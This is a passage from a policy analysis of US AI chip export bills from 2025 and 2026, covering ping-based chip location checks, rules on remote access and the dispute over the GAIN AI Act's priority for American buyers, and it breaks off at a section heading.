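The random number keeps anyone from preparing the answer in advance. The elapsed time then limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, and the message has to go out and back:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

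For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometers of the server, and usually much closer, because cables seldom run straight and network equipment adds delay. Such delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a slow network can cause a chip in an approved location to fail the check but cannot help a distant chip pass.

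The calculation assumes that the signal travels through fiber. Radio signals in air travel at nearly 300,000 kilometers per second, so a smuggler with a microwave link along the whole route could extend the radius to almost 1,500 kilometers. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure.

The usefulness of the result depends on where the server is. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away. A chip that responds to a server in Hanoi within the same time could be in China, because the border is less than 150 kilometers from the city. To rule out China, the round trip to Hanoi would have to take little more than a millisecond, and ordinary network delays could exceed that even for a chip nearby. Using several servers helps because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each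 one.

A successful check shows only that something holding the chip's key is inside the circle. If a smuggler extracted the key, a computer near the server could answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Forwarding the messages to the real chip would not work, because the round trip to Shenzhen would take too long. A chip that does not answer might be in China, but it might also be switched off, stored in a warehouse or running in a data center with no internet connection. The check also does not show who is using the chip.

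### How the bill changed by March 2026

The bill's House drafters had loosened it considerably by mid-July 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft dated July 15 with the changes visible, extended the first deadline from 180 days to one year. It required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one, so the mechanism no longer had to be part of the product. The redraft listed several that would count:

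- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certifications by a U.S.-headquartered company that kept continuous, secure control of the chips;
- ping checks through a landmark server; and
- other methods that Commerce found could verify location with "significant confidence."

The certification option would suit an American cloud company running its own data center abroad. The redraft also removed workload verification and changes to a chip's functionality from the study list. It let Commerce limit the bill to chips marketed for AI data centers and exempted manufacturers such as TSMC that do not design the chips they make.

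Huizenga filed a similar text as an amendment to the 2026 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The draft, dated August 29, was unfinished. It gave Commerce two years to assess further mechanisms but only one year to report the results to Congress, and it still contained a drafter's bracketed question about what record Commerce was supposed to keep.

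The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. Huizenga's office gave the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. Both could be right if the committee followed the voice vote with a recorded one. In the Senate, the last action on S. 1705 was its referral to the Banking Committee, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the legislative tracker wtfvote.us.

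*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's text and compares its deadlines with those of May 2025. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, wants faster and stricter rules. The quoted provisions show three substantive changes besides the deadlines.

The committee's version replaced the requirement to verify a chip's location with a requirement that the mechanism allow reliable verification, as far as practicable, of whether the chip had been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern." This is easier to establish with a ping. The Singapore server in the example can be used to establish that a chip is not in China, but not whether it is in Kuala Lumpur or Johor.

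The committee's text made the reporting duty stricter. Under the May 2025 text, an exporter had to report credible information that something had gone wrong. The committee's text required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that stopped responding would eventually become reportable even without evidence of smuggling.

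Rehman points out that the May 2025 text obliged Commerce to require any further mechanisms it found appropriate, whereas the committee's later text only allowed it to do so.

| | S. 1705, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, August 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required within | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What they must verify | Location | Location | Whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern |
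| Audits named as an option | No | Yes | Yes |
| What an exporter must report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | Same | Failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including signs of tampering |
| Assessment of further mechanisms due | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Further mechanisms | Mandatory within 2 years of the assessment if Commerce finds them appropriate | Mandatory within 2 years of the assessment if Commerce identifies any | Optional for Commerce, within 2 years of the assessment |

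If the committee's version became law in December 2026, exporters might not need any mechanism until December 2027, or the additional ones until December 2030. Under the May 2025 text, the dates would be June 2027 and December 2029. These are outer limits, and Commerce could act sooner.

Pressure from industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association, may have lengthened the deadlines, as Rehman assumes, but this has not been proven. The one-year deadline was already in the July 2025 redraft. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited both industry feedback and technical help from the administration, but did not say which changes came from whom.

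### Back doors, costs and announced inspections

In August 2025, Nvidia argued publicly against building chips with back doors, which allow hidden access, or kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. It said that hackers could exploit such features and that customers would lose trust in American technology. Trust was already a commercial problem for Nvidia, since China's internet regulator had raised security concerns about its H20 chip in July.

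The objection is much stronger against remote disabling than against a location check. A chip that signs a number and returns it gives the server no control over its operation, although the firmware handling the exchange could have flaws that attackers might exploit. The May 2025 text gave some grounds for the broader worry, because it ordered a study of ways to change what a chip could do. It also required Commerce to estimate each method's costs, including any loss of performance and new vulnerabilities.

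House drafters answered with a list of disclaimers. Under the July and August drafts, nothing in the act could be read as requiring Commerce to impose:

- a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a device from working outside a set area;
- a mechanism that would weaken a chip's cybersecurity; or
- location verification built into the hardware.

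These disclaimers meant that the act did not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, but they did not stop Commerce from requiring one under any other authority it had.

The drafts also addressed the risk that buyers would turn to foreign chips without tracking. Commerce would have to assess each year how competitive foreign AI chips were and could extend American export rules to them where legally possible. If enough foreign chips were still available to undermine the act, Commerce could waive the act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice and a quantitative justification.

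Supporters described the bill as a modest addition to existing security practice. In the House committee's statement, Huizenga said it would scale up "best security practices," and Moolenaar said it carried out the location verification that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for. Committee chairman Brian Mast said that exporting advanced chips required confidence that they would not reach the Chinese military.

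FDD Action, an advocacy group that urged members to vote for the bill, described it in an *Action Alert* (2026) as requiring chipmakers to adopt "technical security measures." This overstated what the committee approved. By Rehman's reading, the committee's text offered about four kinds of mechanism, any one of which would be enough if Commerce accepted it, so Commerce could settle for audits that involved no new technology.

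That option is the bill's main weakness as a measure against smuggling. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. The defendants in one American smuggling case allegedly went further, staging dummy servers in a warehouse and using hair dryers to remove and reattach labels, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill.

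An auditor who counted boxes and read serial numbers could miss a scheme like that. Checking during the visit that each chip returns a signed reply would make the scheme much harder, and Commerce could require this check by regulation. Rehman also wants the record of chips' locations and users to be mandatory. It has been optional since the first draft, although auditors would struggle to spot missing chips without it.

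### Renting chips over the internet

A location check would not detect a Chinese company that rents computing power abroad. Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent buys 10,000 Nvidia chips and keeps them in its data center near Kuala Lumpur. A developer in Beijing then rents them over the internet to train a model. The chips never leave their licensed location. Even as revised, the GAIN AI Act would not have covered the buyer.

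Export controls generally apply when someone moves an item or transfers it to another party, but with remote access the chips stay where they are. Akin's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024) explained that American law let the government regulate the export of such chips but not foreigners' remote access to them. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed to change this with H.R. 2683, the Remote Access Security Act. In his office's *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026), he called the gap a real tool for China's Communist Party to get around the controls.

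The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act. Its definition has several conditions:

- a foreign person uses an item under U.S. export jurisdiction;
- the person connects through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's location;
- the access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent; and
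- the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The bill would extend the statute's provisions on licenses, violations and penalties to remote access. It would not lower the level of intent prosecutors must prove in a criminal case. Before issuing rules, Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees what the risk is, how the rules would address it and what economic effects are likely, but would not need their approval.

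H.R. 2683 would restrict customers only if Commerce found a serious risk and issued a rule. In the Malaysian example, the rule could require the data center's owner to get a license before serving the developer in Beijing. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) omitted these conditions in asserting that, as a result of the bill, adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled technology. The law firm Baker McKenzie more accurately described the bill as authorizing Commerce to extend existing controls if it makes the necessary determination.

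The power would also be broad, because the definition is not limited to AI chips or to customers from China. A future administration could use it against cloud customers almost anywhere if it found a serious risk. One argument for leaving some rentals alone is that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exporter has little control over a chip after delivery. Another is that strict rules on renting could encourage Chinese developers to seek smuggled chips instead.

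Lawler had been trying to pass the measure since 2024. That year, he tried to add it to the House defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36*, which had an even wider definition that included any other form of access Commerce specified by regulation. The House passed a separate bill that September, as Akin reported, but it did not become law. Lawler reintroduced the measure in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0 the same week, according to the Office of Michael Lawler's *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously* (2025).

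The full House passed H.R. 2683 on January 12, 2026. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that Lawler brought it up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The vote was 369–22, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a record from the legislative tracker The Lobby.

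### What happened to both bills in the 2026 defense bill

Lawler filed the remote access measure as an amendment to the House's fiscal 2026 defense bill in early September 2025, a few days after the date on Huizenga's draft. The amendment, a second document titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), had the same definition and the same duty to inform Congress as the bill the House passed four months later.

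The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members can offer on the floor. Its *House Report 119-255* (2025), issued on September 9, limited members to the amendments it listed, which included neither chip proposal. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 3838*, a guide to the floor amendments, lists two from Huizenga, on NATO members' defense spending and China's efforts to acquire foreign ports, and one from Lawler, recognizing the service of former Cadet Nurses.

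The committee took 16 recorded votes that day, mostly on Democratic requests to allow other amendments. None of the votes concerned chips, so no member had to oppose the proposals publicly.

The House passed its defense bill the next day without the Chip Security Act, the Remote Access Security Act or the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). The AI amendments Akin singled out were much narrower. One required annual reports on the Defense Department's use of AI in its business practices, and another ordered an analysis of tools for countering adversaries' AI.

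Senators apparently did not file either bill as an amendment to the Senate defense bill, which passed on October 9. The Senate companion to the Remote Access Security Act, S. 3519, came after that vote, because the Senate numbers its bills in order and Banks introduced S. 3150 on November 6. When negotiations over the final text began, the Senate bill included only one of the three chip proposals, the GAIN AI Act, and the House bill had no chip provision for its negotiators to defend.

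## The dispute over chip supply and exports, September to November 2025

The GAIN AI Act was the only chip measure in either chamber's defense bill, so the argument over chip exports in the fall of 2025 was largely about whether it should stay there. Its supporters believed sales to China came at the expense of American buyers. Nvidia and much of the chip industry denied this and said no seller could meet the act's conditions in practice. The two sides also disagreed about whether selling chips to Chinese developers keeps them dependent on American technology or helps them catch up.

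### The case for serving American buyers first

Supporters based their case on a chip shortage. In SA 3714, printed in the Congressional Record, Banks and Warren wrote that demand for advanced AI chips far exceeded supply, that American buyers were waiting many months for the latest ones, and that chips made for China and its close partners were taking up production capacity those buyers needed. If that is right, every chip sold to a Chinese company delays an American order, and the obvious remedy is to fill American orders first and export what remains.

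Banks said on Steve Bannon's podcast in September that the act would stop chip exports to adversaries while there was "a backlog or demand" for the chips in the United States, according to Washington Technology. Warren stressed in *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that without the act, small businesses and startups would wait in line behind China's technology giants.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass, a conservative policy group, made the argument most fully in a September 9 letter. They wrote that chip supply was tight because of limited capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and that some analysts expected this to last through 2028. They said the H20 and the Blackwell chips under consideration for China used the same memory stacks, substrates and packaging lines as chips for Americans.

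The letter also argued that if Nvidia could easily meet American demand, as the company claimed, it could truthfully make the certification and keep exporting, so the act would have very little effect on it.

Other supporters came from national security. In the week that Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping, a group of former officials and policy experts urged congressional leaders to pass the act. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* lists as signers Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, Feith, and Chris McGuire, another former National Security Council official. On this view, selling a scarce chip to an American developer helps that developer and holds back the Chinese one that would otherwise have bought it.

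Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further, objecting to the H20 sales themselves in July 2025, before the bill existed. It acknowledged that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20. But Huawei struggled to produce them in volume, and no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which is important for inference. This argument against the sales applies whether or not American buyers are waiting for chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the planned H200 sales "crazy" in January 2026 and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

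### The case against the act

Nvidia said the bill was an attempt to "solve a problem that does not exist" and that the company never deprived American customers in order to serve the rest of the world (Malaya's *Nvidia says GAIN AI Act would restrict competition* (2025)). It added in a statement to Tom's Hardware that its foreign sales expanded the market for many American businesses (*'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025)).

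The Semiconductor Industry Association objected more broadly that Congress had added the measure without the usual committee review. It said the conditions were so strict that companies would find it "virtually impossible" to certify compliance, and that foreign customers would come to see American supply as unreliable and look elsewhere. The association also pointed out that some of the covered chips had limited demand in the United States. This seriously weakens the supporters' case for those chips, because blocking their export does little for American buyers unless the factory can make something else instead.

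The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association with about 80 member companies, also opposed the act. ITI (2025) wrote in a letter that the act would complicate export licensing and strain BIS, while Chinese competitors would face no such burden. It opposed the Chip Security Act on similar grounds, predicting that Chinese chipmakers would market their products as free of tracking. ITI also asked for narrower rules in the Remote Access Security Act. It said a version that Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had filed as an amendment to the Senate defense bill had some improvements but still needed to be more specific.

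Free-market critics thought the GAIN AI Act misused export controls. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, made this argument in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The controls were originally meant to keep the most advanced technology from China. The act would instead have allowed or blocked a sale depending on whether American buyers were waiting for chips, which has no bearing on what a chip can do in a Chinese data center. *Reason* magazine called the measure protectionism for much the same reason.

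Supporters could answer that computing power is a strategic resource, so its distribution matters to security. But that argument holds only if exports take chips from Americans. Howell also overstated his case when he described the affected chips as otherwise unrestricted for Chinese buyers, because the H20 had needed a license since April.

### Did sales to China lengthen American waits?

The supporters' main evidence was that in late 2024, customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell production about 12 months ahead. Their letter also cited press reports that TSMC had sold all its advanced packaging capacity until 2025 and that supply problems were limiting Nvidia's deliveries. These reports are good evidence of a shortage, but they date from May to November 2024, when Blackwell was new. They do not show that chips for China caused the shortage, or that the waits were as long a year later.

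For 2025, supporters relied on a remark by Jensen Huang on Nvidia's August 27 earnings call. Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass quoted him as saying everything was sold out, including the H100 and H200. The fuller quotation in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100/H200 GPUs are not sold out* (2025) is less clear, because Huang introduced the claim as "the buzz" and went on to describe large cloud companies renting capacity from one another.

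Nvidia responded on September 2 that its cloud partners could rent out every H100 and H200 they had online, but that it had enough of both chips to fill every order "without delay," according to the statement carried by TipRanks. The two accounts can both be true, because a startup that wants computing power this week has to rent chips that are already installed, even if Nvidia has new ones in stock. Tom's Hardware thought the accounts were incompatible, but Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, distinguished cloud demand from chip supply in the same way, as reported in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Triolo also suggested that long waits might be a normal part of ordering advanced GPUs.

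In its denial, however, Nvidia promised delivery without delay only for the H100 and H200. It said that H20 sales had not reduced the supply of Blackwell, its newer and more powerful line, but it did not rule out a wait for those chips.

Other observers also disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, told Transformer that since 2022 customers had wanted many more Nvidia chips than TSMC could make, so any chip for China would have meant one fewer for another customer. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund added that the H20 and the chips sold to Americans had the same components and came from the same factories. In theory, Nvidia could make more Blackwell chips instead of H20s.

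The timing suggests that the H20 did not cause the waits of mid-2025. Nvidia had needed a license to sell the chip in China since April, and by late August it had shipped none under the licenses it had received. It also had unsold H20s, and selling existing stock uses no production capacity.

Producing new H20s could have affected supply for other buyers. Chief financial officer Colette Kress told analysts that Nvidia should ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased, and that it could supply more if orders came in (Capital Brief). Those sales would have equaled about 5 to 12 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter just ended, which was $41 billion, according to Fortune. Revenue is only a rough guide to factory capacity, but H20 sales were probably too small to explain a year-long queue, though large enough to matter to some buyers.

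Whether they would have mattered depends on whether the two kinds of chips share a bottleneck. Suppose a packaging plant can handle 12,000 processors a month. The model that Americans want contains two processors, and the export model contains one. American customers order 6,000 chips a month, which uses the whole plant. If the chipmaker also builds 2,000 export chips, the number left for Americans is:

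(12,000 − 2,000) ÷ 2 = 5,000

The American backlog then grows by 1,000 chips a month. After six months it is 6,000 chips, and a new customer waits 6,000 ÷ 5,000 = 1.2 months for the plant to clear it. If Americans ordered only 4,000 chips a month, the plant would have capacity for both models and the exports would delay no one.

Suppose the export model goes through an older packaging line that cannot handle the American model, which has its own line with room for 10,000 processors a month. Americans get 5,000 chips with or without the exports, so canceling the exports would not shorten their wait.

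| Packaging | American orders per month | Export chips per month | Chips delivered to Americans | Monthly growth in American backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no exports | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Shared and full | 6,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Shared with room to spare | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Separate, no exports | 6,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Separate | 6,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

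Real chips need wafers, memory and packaging. Two models may share only some of these, and the dispute depends on whether they share the scarcest one. Supporters described the second row of the table, while Nvidia's statements fit either of the last two situations, spare capacity or separate lines. Figures on how TSMC and the memory makers divided their capacity between the H20 and Blackwell would have settled the dispute, but neither side published any.

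MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* presented the planned B30A, a Blackwell chip for China, as a reason for the act. Because the B30A shared the B300's underlying design, it would very likely have competed with American orders for the same inputs. Nvidia's denial concerned the H20, not the B30A. The case that large B30A sales would have lengthened American waits is fairly strong, though the evidence that past H20 sales did so is weak.

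Limited electricity complicates this conclusion. Brookings quoted two earnings calls from late October, in which Amazon's Andy Jassy said the bottleneck might be power and could later move to chips, and Microsoft's Amy Hood said her company had been short of space or power in recent years rather than processors. A company short of space or power cannot use extra chips immediately. But the experience of two of the world's largest buyers is poor evidence about startups, the customers Warren wanted to help.

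### A priority rule or an export ban?

Formally, the act gave American buyers priority, and a chipmaker could sell to China once they had declined the chips. Transformer therefore said it was not an export ban. The Semiconductor Industry Association thought it would lead to license denials for a wide range of chips. The two descriptions differ mostly because of the condition that a seller have no backlog of American requests.

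If American demand always exceeds supply, the certification condition blocks every license. Suppose orders exceed production by just 1 percent each month. Some American customer is always waiting, so the seller can never truthfully certify that none is. BIS then has to deny every application, even when the seller fills 99 percent of its orders or the Chinese customer wants only a few chips.

This created a difficulty for both sides. If Allen was right about the market since 2022, a rule like this would have blocked nearly every sale to China for three years. The supporters' best evidence of harm was therefore also good evidence that they were proposing a ban. And if Nvidia really could fill every order without delay, it should have had little trouble certifying that it could.

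Nvidia's position is more consistent if a backlog can exist without a shortage, which is quite possible in a large business. Suppose a chipmaker has 1,000 American customers, and on any given day each has a 99.9 percent chance of having no overdue order. If delays are independent, the chance that no customer is waiting is:

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

A seller this reliable would still fail the test on almost two days out of three. At 99 percent reliability per customer, the chance of a day without a backlog falls to about 1 in 23,000. Real delays tend to cluster, so days without a backlog are more common than calculated here. Still, a rule that allows no backlog is far stricter than one that requires supply to be generally adequate.

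SA 3714 was also inconsistent about which chip shortages would justify restricting exports. Its opening statement of policy favored restrictions while Americans could not get "those same chips," but its binding text extended the backlog test to any "comparable" chip. The difference could determine whether the H20 could be exported. Few Americans wanted one, so a rule limited to the same chip would probably have allowed most sales despite a Blackwell backlog.

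S. 3150, the November bill, came closer to the economic distinction between shared and separate bottlenecks. In the Congressional Record text, it treated two chips as comparable if their production was similar, which roughly tracks that distinction. But two packaging lines of similar design can be completely separate, and stopping one would not help customers of the other.

Brookings objected that regulators could always second-guess the bill's allowance for standard lead times, particularly since chipmakers depend on outside factories and cannot foresee every delay. The allowance could also have badly weakened the rule, because if customers routinely wait 12 months for a new chip, a seller could argue that this is the standard lead time and that no one in the queue is overdue. An administration could have accepted that argument if it wanted to approve sales, or insisted on the lead times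 of a normal market if it did not.

A chipmaker might also have raised its prices until American demand fell to what it could supply. With no American orders waiting, it could then have exported freely, provided Chinese customers did not get better terms. The startups would again have lost out, this time because they could not afford the chips.

If its supporters were right about chip supply, the September text would have worked much like a ban on sales to China. If Nvidia was right, it would probably have delayed sales by a few weeks, with a standing risk that one late order would stop a shipment. The November bill was more workable but left much more for BIS to decide. The administration apparently did not consider such conditions impossible. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) stated that the administration's January 2026 rule on H200 exports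 incorporated the act's core principles.

### Do exports keep Chinese developers dependent?

Huang has long argued that export controls give Chinese companies a protected market in which to build alternatives. Developers write software for the chips they have, and moving it to another company's hardware takes time and money. According to this argument, if Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, they have less reason to switch, Huawei has fewer customers to learn from, and American companies earn money for research. The White House adviser David Sacks argued similarly, warning that developing countries might end up running Chinese models on Huawei systems.

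ITI pointed to signs that this was already happening. Citing the Financial Times, it wrote that China was tripling its chip production capacity. It called the surge a direct reaction to American controls. Howell cited a CSIS warning from early 2023 about "designing out," in which foreign companies remove American components from their products until American export rules no longer apply to them.

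Anthropic and Feith both thought Beijing would pursue self-reliance whatever the United States sold it. In the June 2026 testimony, Feith pointed out that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and other industries without comparable American controls to push it. Feith therefore expected looser controls to help that effort rather than stop it, because Chinese developers could train better models on American chips while domestic chipmakers caught up. The developers could then use those models to compete with American companies in other countries.

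The best available figures show a very large gap between Chinese and American chip output. Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the American total. He also told senators that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that a Huawei chip released in 2026 lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

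Feith favors tighter controls, and the production figures count only Huawei on the Chinese side. But other Chinese manufacturers could not plausibly produce enough to close the gap. The estimate is also compatible with ITI's claim about tripling capacity, because output can grow rapidly from a small base and still be small. If Huawei's 2026 output tripled three more times, it would reach between about a quarter and just under two-thirds of what the United States was expected to produce in 2026.

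The gap does not settle the argument about dependence. Huang could reply that controls cause harm over a decade, and that a company with 2 percent of American output today may be a serious rival by 2035. No one can observe how fast Huawei would have grown if Chinese developers had always been free to buy from Nvidia. The short-term effect of exports is clearer. When domestic chips are this scarce, each American chip mostly adds to China's computing power and only partly replaces a Chinese one.

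Beijing's behavior is harder to interpret. China's internet regulator questioned the H20's security, and Nvidia denied that the chip contained back doors. By late August, Chinese customers had still taken no deliveries under the new licenses. The administration agreed to H200 sales in December, but Feith testified that China had received none of those chips either as of April 2026, partly because of restrictive American licensing rules and perhaps also because of resistance from the Chinese government.

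Feith offered several explanations for that resistance. Some officials may have wanted to force developers to use Huawei's chips. Others may have been holding out for Blackwell, or may have known that Chinese companies were already getting better chips through smuggling, overseas purchases and cloud rental. The developers seem to have wanted American hardware. Feith cited public complaints by leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek about chip shortages, and an independent estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total computing power through 2025.

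This partly supports Huang, since a government that discourages its companies from buying a foreign chip presumably thinks they could become dependent on it. But a strategy of keeping China dependent on American chips may not work, because Beijing can limit purchases whenever it judges domestic chips to be good enough, or let in just enough American chips to cover a shortage. The smuggling estimate also suggests that developers remained attached to Nvidia's products even when the United States barred their sale.

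The GAIN AI Act did not fit well with either view of chip exports to China. It was too weak if exports mainly help China catch up, because it would have allowed them whenever American buyers had enough chips. Those who think exports make China usefully dependent on American technology would have seen sales interrupted when supply was tight, though mostly left alone otherwise. The act made the most sense to someone who thought the effect on China was uncertain but the harm to American buyers was real.

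### The Diffusion Rule comparison and compliance costs

Nvidia compared the act to the AI Diffusion Rule, calling that rule "self-defeating" and arguing against its revival. The comparison was politically useful because it linked a Republican senator's amendment to a Biden policy that Trump had rejected.

The comparison to the Diffusion Rule also had some basis in SA 3714's near-worldwide license rule, which by the Semiconductor Industry Association's count would extend restrictions to more than 140 countries. But the texts do not support Howell's comparison of the right of first refusal itself to the Diffusion Rule, which had relied on country tiers and caps. By November, the comparison was much weaker because the revised bills had dropped the license rule.

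The complaints about compliance costs were more specific. The Semiconductor Industry Association said that publishing prices, as the September text required, would raise antitrust problems because companies can coordinate prices more easily when they can see each other's. Brookings worried that foreign chipmakers would use the notices in their own negotiations. It also argued that customers will offer less if they know an American buyer can take over the deal at the last minute. S. 3150 addressed part of this problem by letting sellers withhold prices and contract terms, but Chinese customers would still face uncertainty because the rule was meant to let American buyers take over their deals.

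BIS would have had to run the new system with resources that ITI called limited. ITI wanted Congress to fund the agency's enforcement of existing rules before adding new ones, and it supported the administration's request for a $122 million increase. Howell also predicted slower deliveries to American customers as paperwork built up. That seems unlikely except as an indirect effect, because domestic sales needed no license.

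None of the critics published an estimate of compliance costs. Reason cited a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, which found that export controls had reduced the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion within 20 days. That figure measures investors' reaction to earlier controls that barred sales outright, so it provides little evidence of the additional cost of a priority rule.

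Industry groups also warned that lost sales would reduce research spending. This argument is weak in a real shortage, because American customers would buy the chips that Chinese customers could not, but it is stronger for chips that few Americans want. If a Blackwell backlog had blocked exports of finished H20s, Nvidia would have had trouble selling them elsewhere. The company took a $4.5 billion charge after the April 2025 restrictions, which gives a rough idea of the possible loss.

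### What the cloud companies stood to gain

Large technology companies were slow to take sides in public. Before the Senate vote, Transformer reported that none of the leading AI developers had published a formal position on the act, although Amodei openly supported export controls. MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an opponent of Nvidia, suggested without evidence that the developers were afraid Nvidia would move them to the back of the line for chips. Some observers thought Anthropic could speak more freely because it also used chips from Amazon and Google.

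On November 13, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had joined Microsoft in backing the act and that Anthropic also supported it. According to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025), the report relied on people familiar with the matter and said Meta and Google had taken no position. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* also named Microsoft as a supporter in December. Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, were therefore working against the company, apparently without arguing publicly for the act.

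Amazon and Microsoft had an interest in priority access. S. 3150 would probably have let the seller choose among American buyers, and a cloud company that could take a whole shipment had an advantage over a startup that wanted 500 chips. The bill could also have limited the growth of Chinese cloud companies that compete with Amazon and Microsoft abroad.

The license exemption for trusted American companies may have mattered more to them. It first appeared in the revised bills, released in the weeks before the Journal's report. investingLive (2025), a market news site, reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favored this clause because it would ease their operations abroad. That would explain why Microsoft backed a bill about chip shortages only weeks after Hood told investors that chips had not been its main constraint. A company short of space and power at home gains more from easier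 expansion overseas than from earlier access to Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic's support is harder to explain by commercial interest alone. It had opposed H20 exports in July, before the act or the exemption existed, although limits on Chinese developers also helped it as their competitor. In September 2026, it left the industry association ITI because the group was lobbying against three export control bills, including the Chip Security Act, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

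## How the chip measure was removed, September to December 2025

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the defense bill on October 9, 2025. Within eight weeks, negotiators had left it out of the final text. They worked in private, and none of them seems to have explained the decision publicly. The votes, the texts, and remarks by Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and several senators are on the record. But reporters learned of the White House's November requests to Congress, and of the decision itself, from unnamed sources.

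### The White House's first attempt

By September 26, before the Senate voted, White House AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to take the measure out of their bill, according to the law firm Akin and a newsletter from another firm, Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025).

The administration objected to the act mainly on commercial grounds. It wanted American chips to dominate world markets and thought the act would burden foreign buyers and push them toward other suppliers, especially Chinese ones. It also wanted to protect recent deals, including the August arrangement for H20 sales to China, which the act could have blocked. American companies were also negotiating to supply chips worth billions of dollars to the United Arab Emirates. SA 3714's near-worldwide license rule would probably have covered the Emirates, though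 its duty to serve Americans first might not have.

Sacks made a broader version of the argument on X. He warned that China was rapidly reducing its reliance on American chips and that the United States could lose the AI race to Huawei unless it let its companies sell more widely, particularly to allies.

Meanwhile, Nvidia campaigned publicly against the measure. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*, a press report reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the company portrayed it as the work of "doomers," a label for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Banks presented the bill as an "America First" policy and said of the opposition, "I don't know how anybody could be against this."

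Relations between Sacks and Warren, the measure's leading Democrat, were already poor. In a September 17 letter about ethics rules rather than chips, Warren and seven other members of Congress had asked whether Sacks had exceeded the 130 workdays a year that the law allows a special government employee.

Sacks's request failed in the Senate. Armed Services chair Roger Wicker and senior Democrat Jack Reed backed the measure, and Majority Leader John Thune was trying to move a defense bill that had stalled on the floor. On October 9, the Senate adopted Wicker's package by unanimous consent. Any senator could have objected, but that would have delayed the whole bill, and apparently no Republican was willing to do that over the chip provision, even with the White House opposed.

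### Who could keep or drop it

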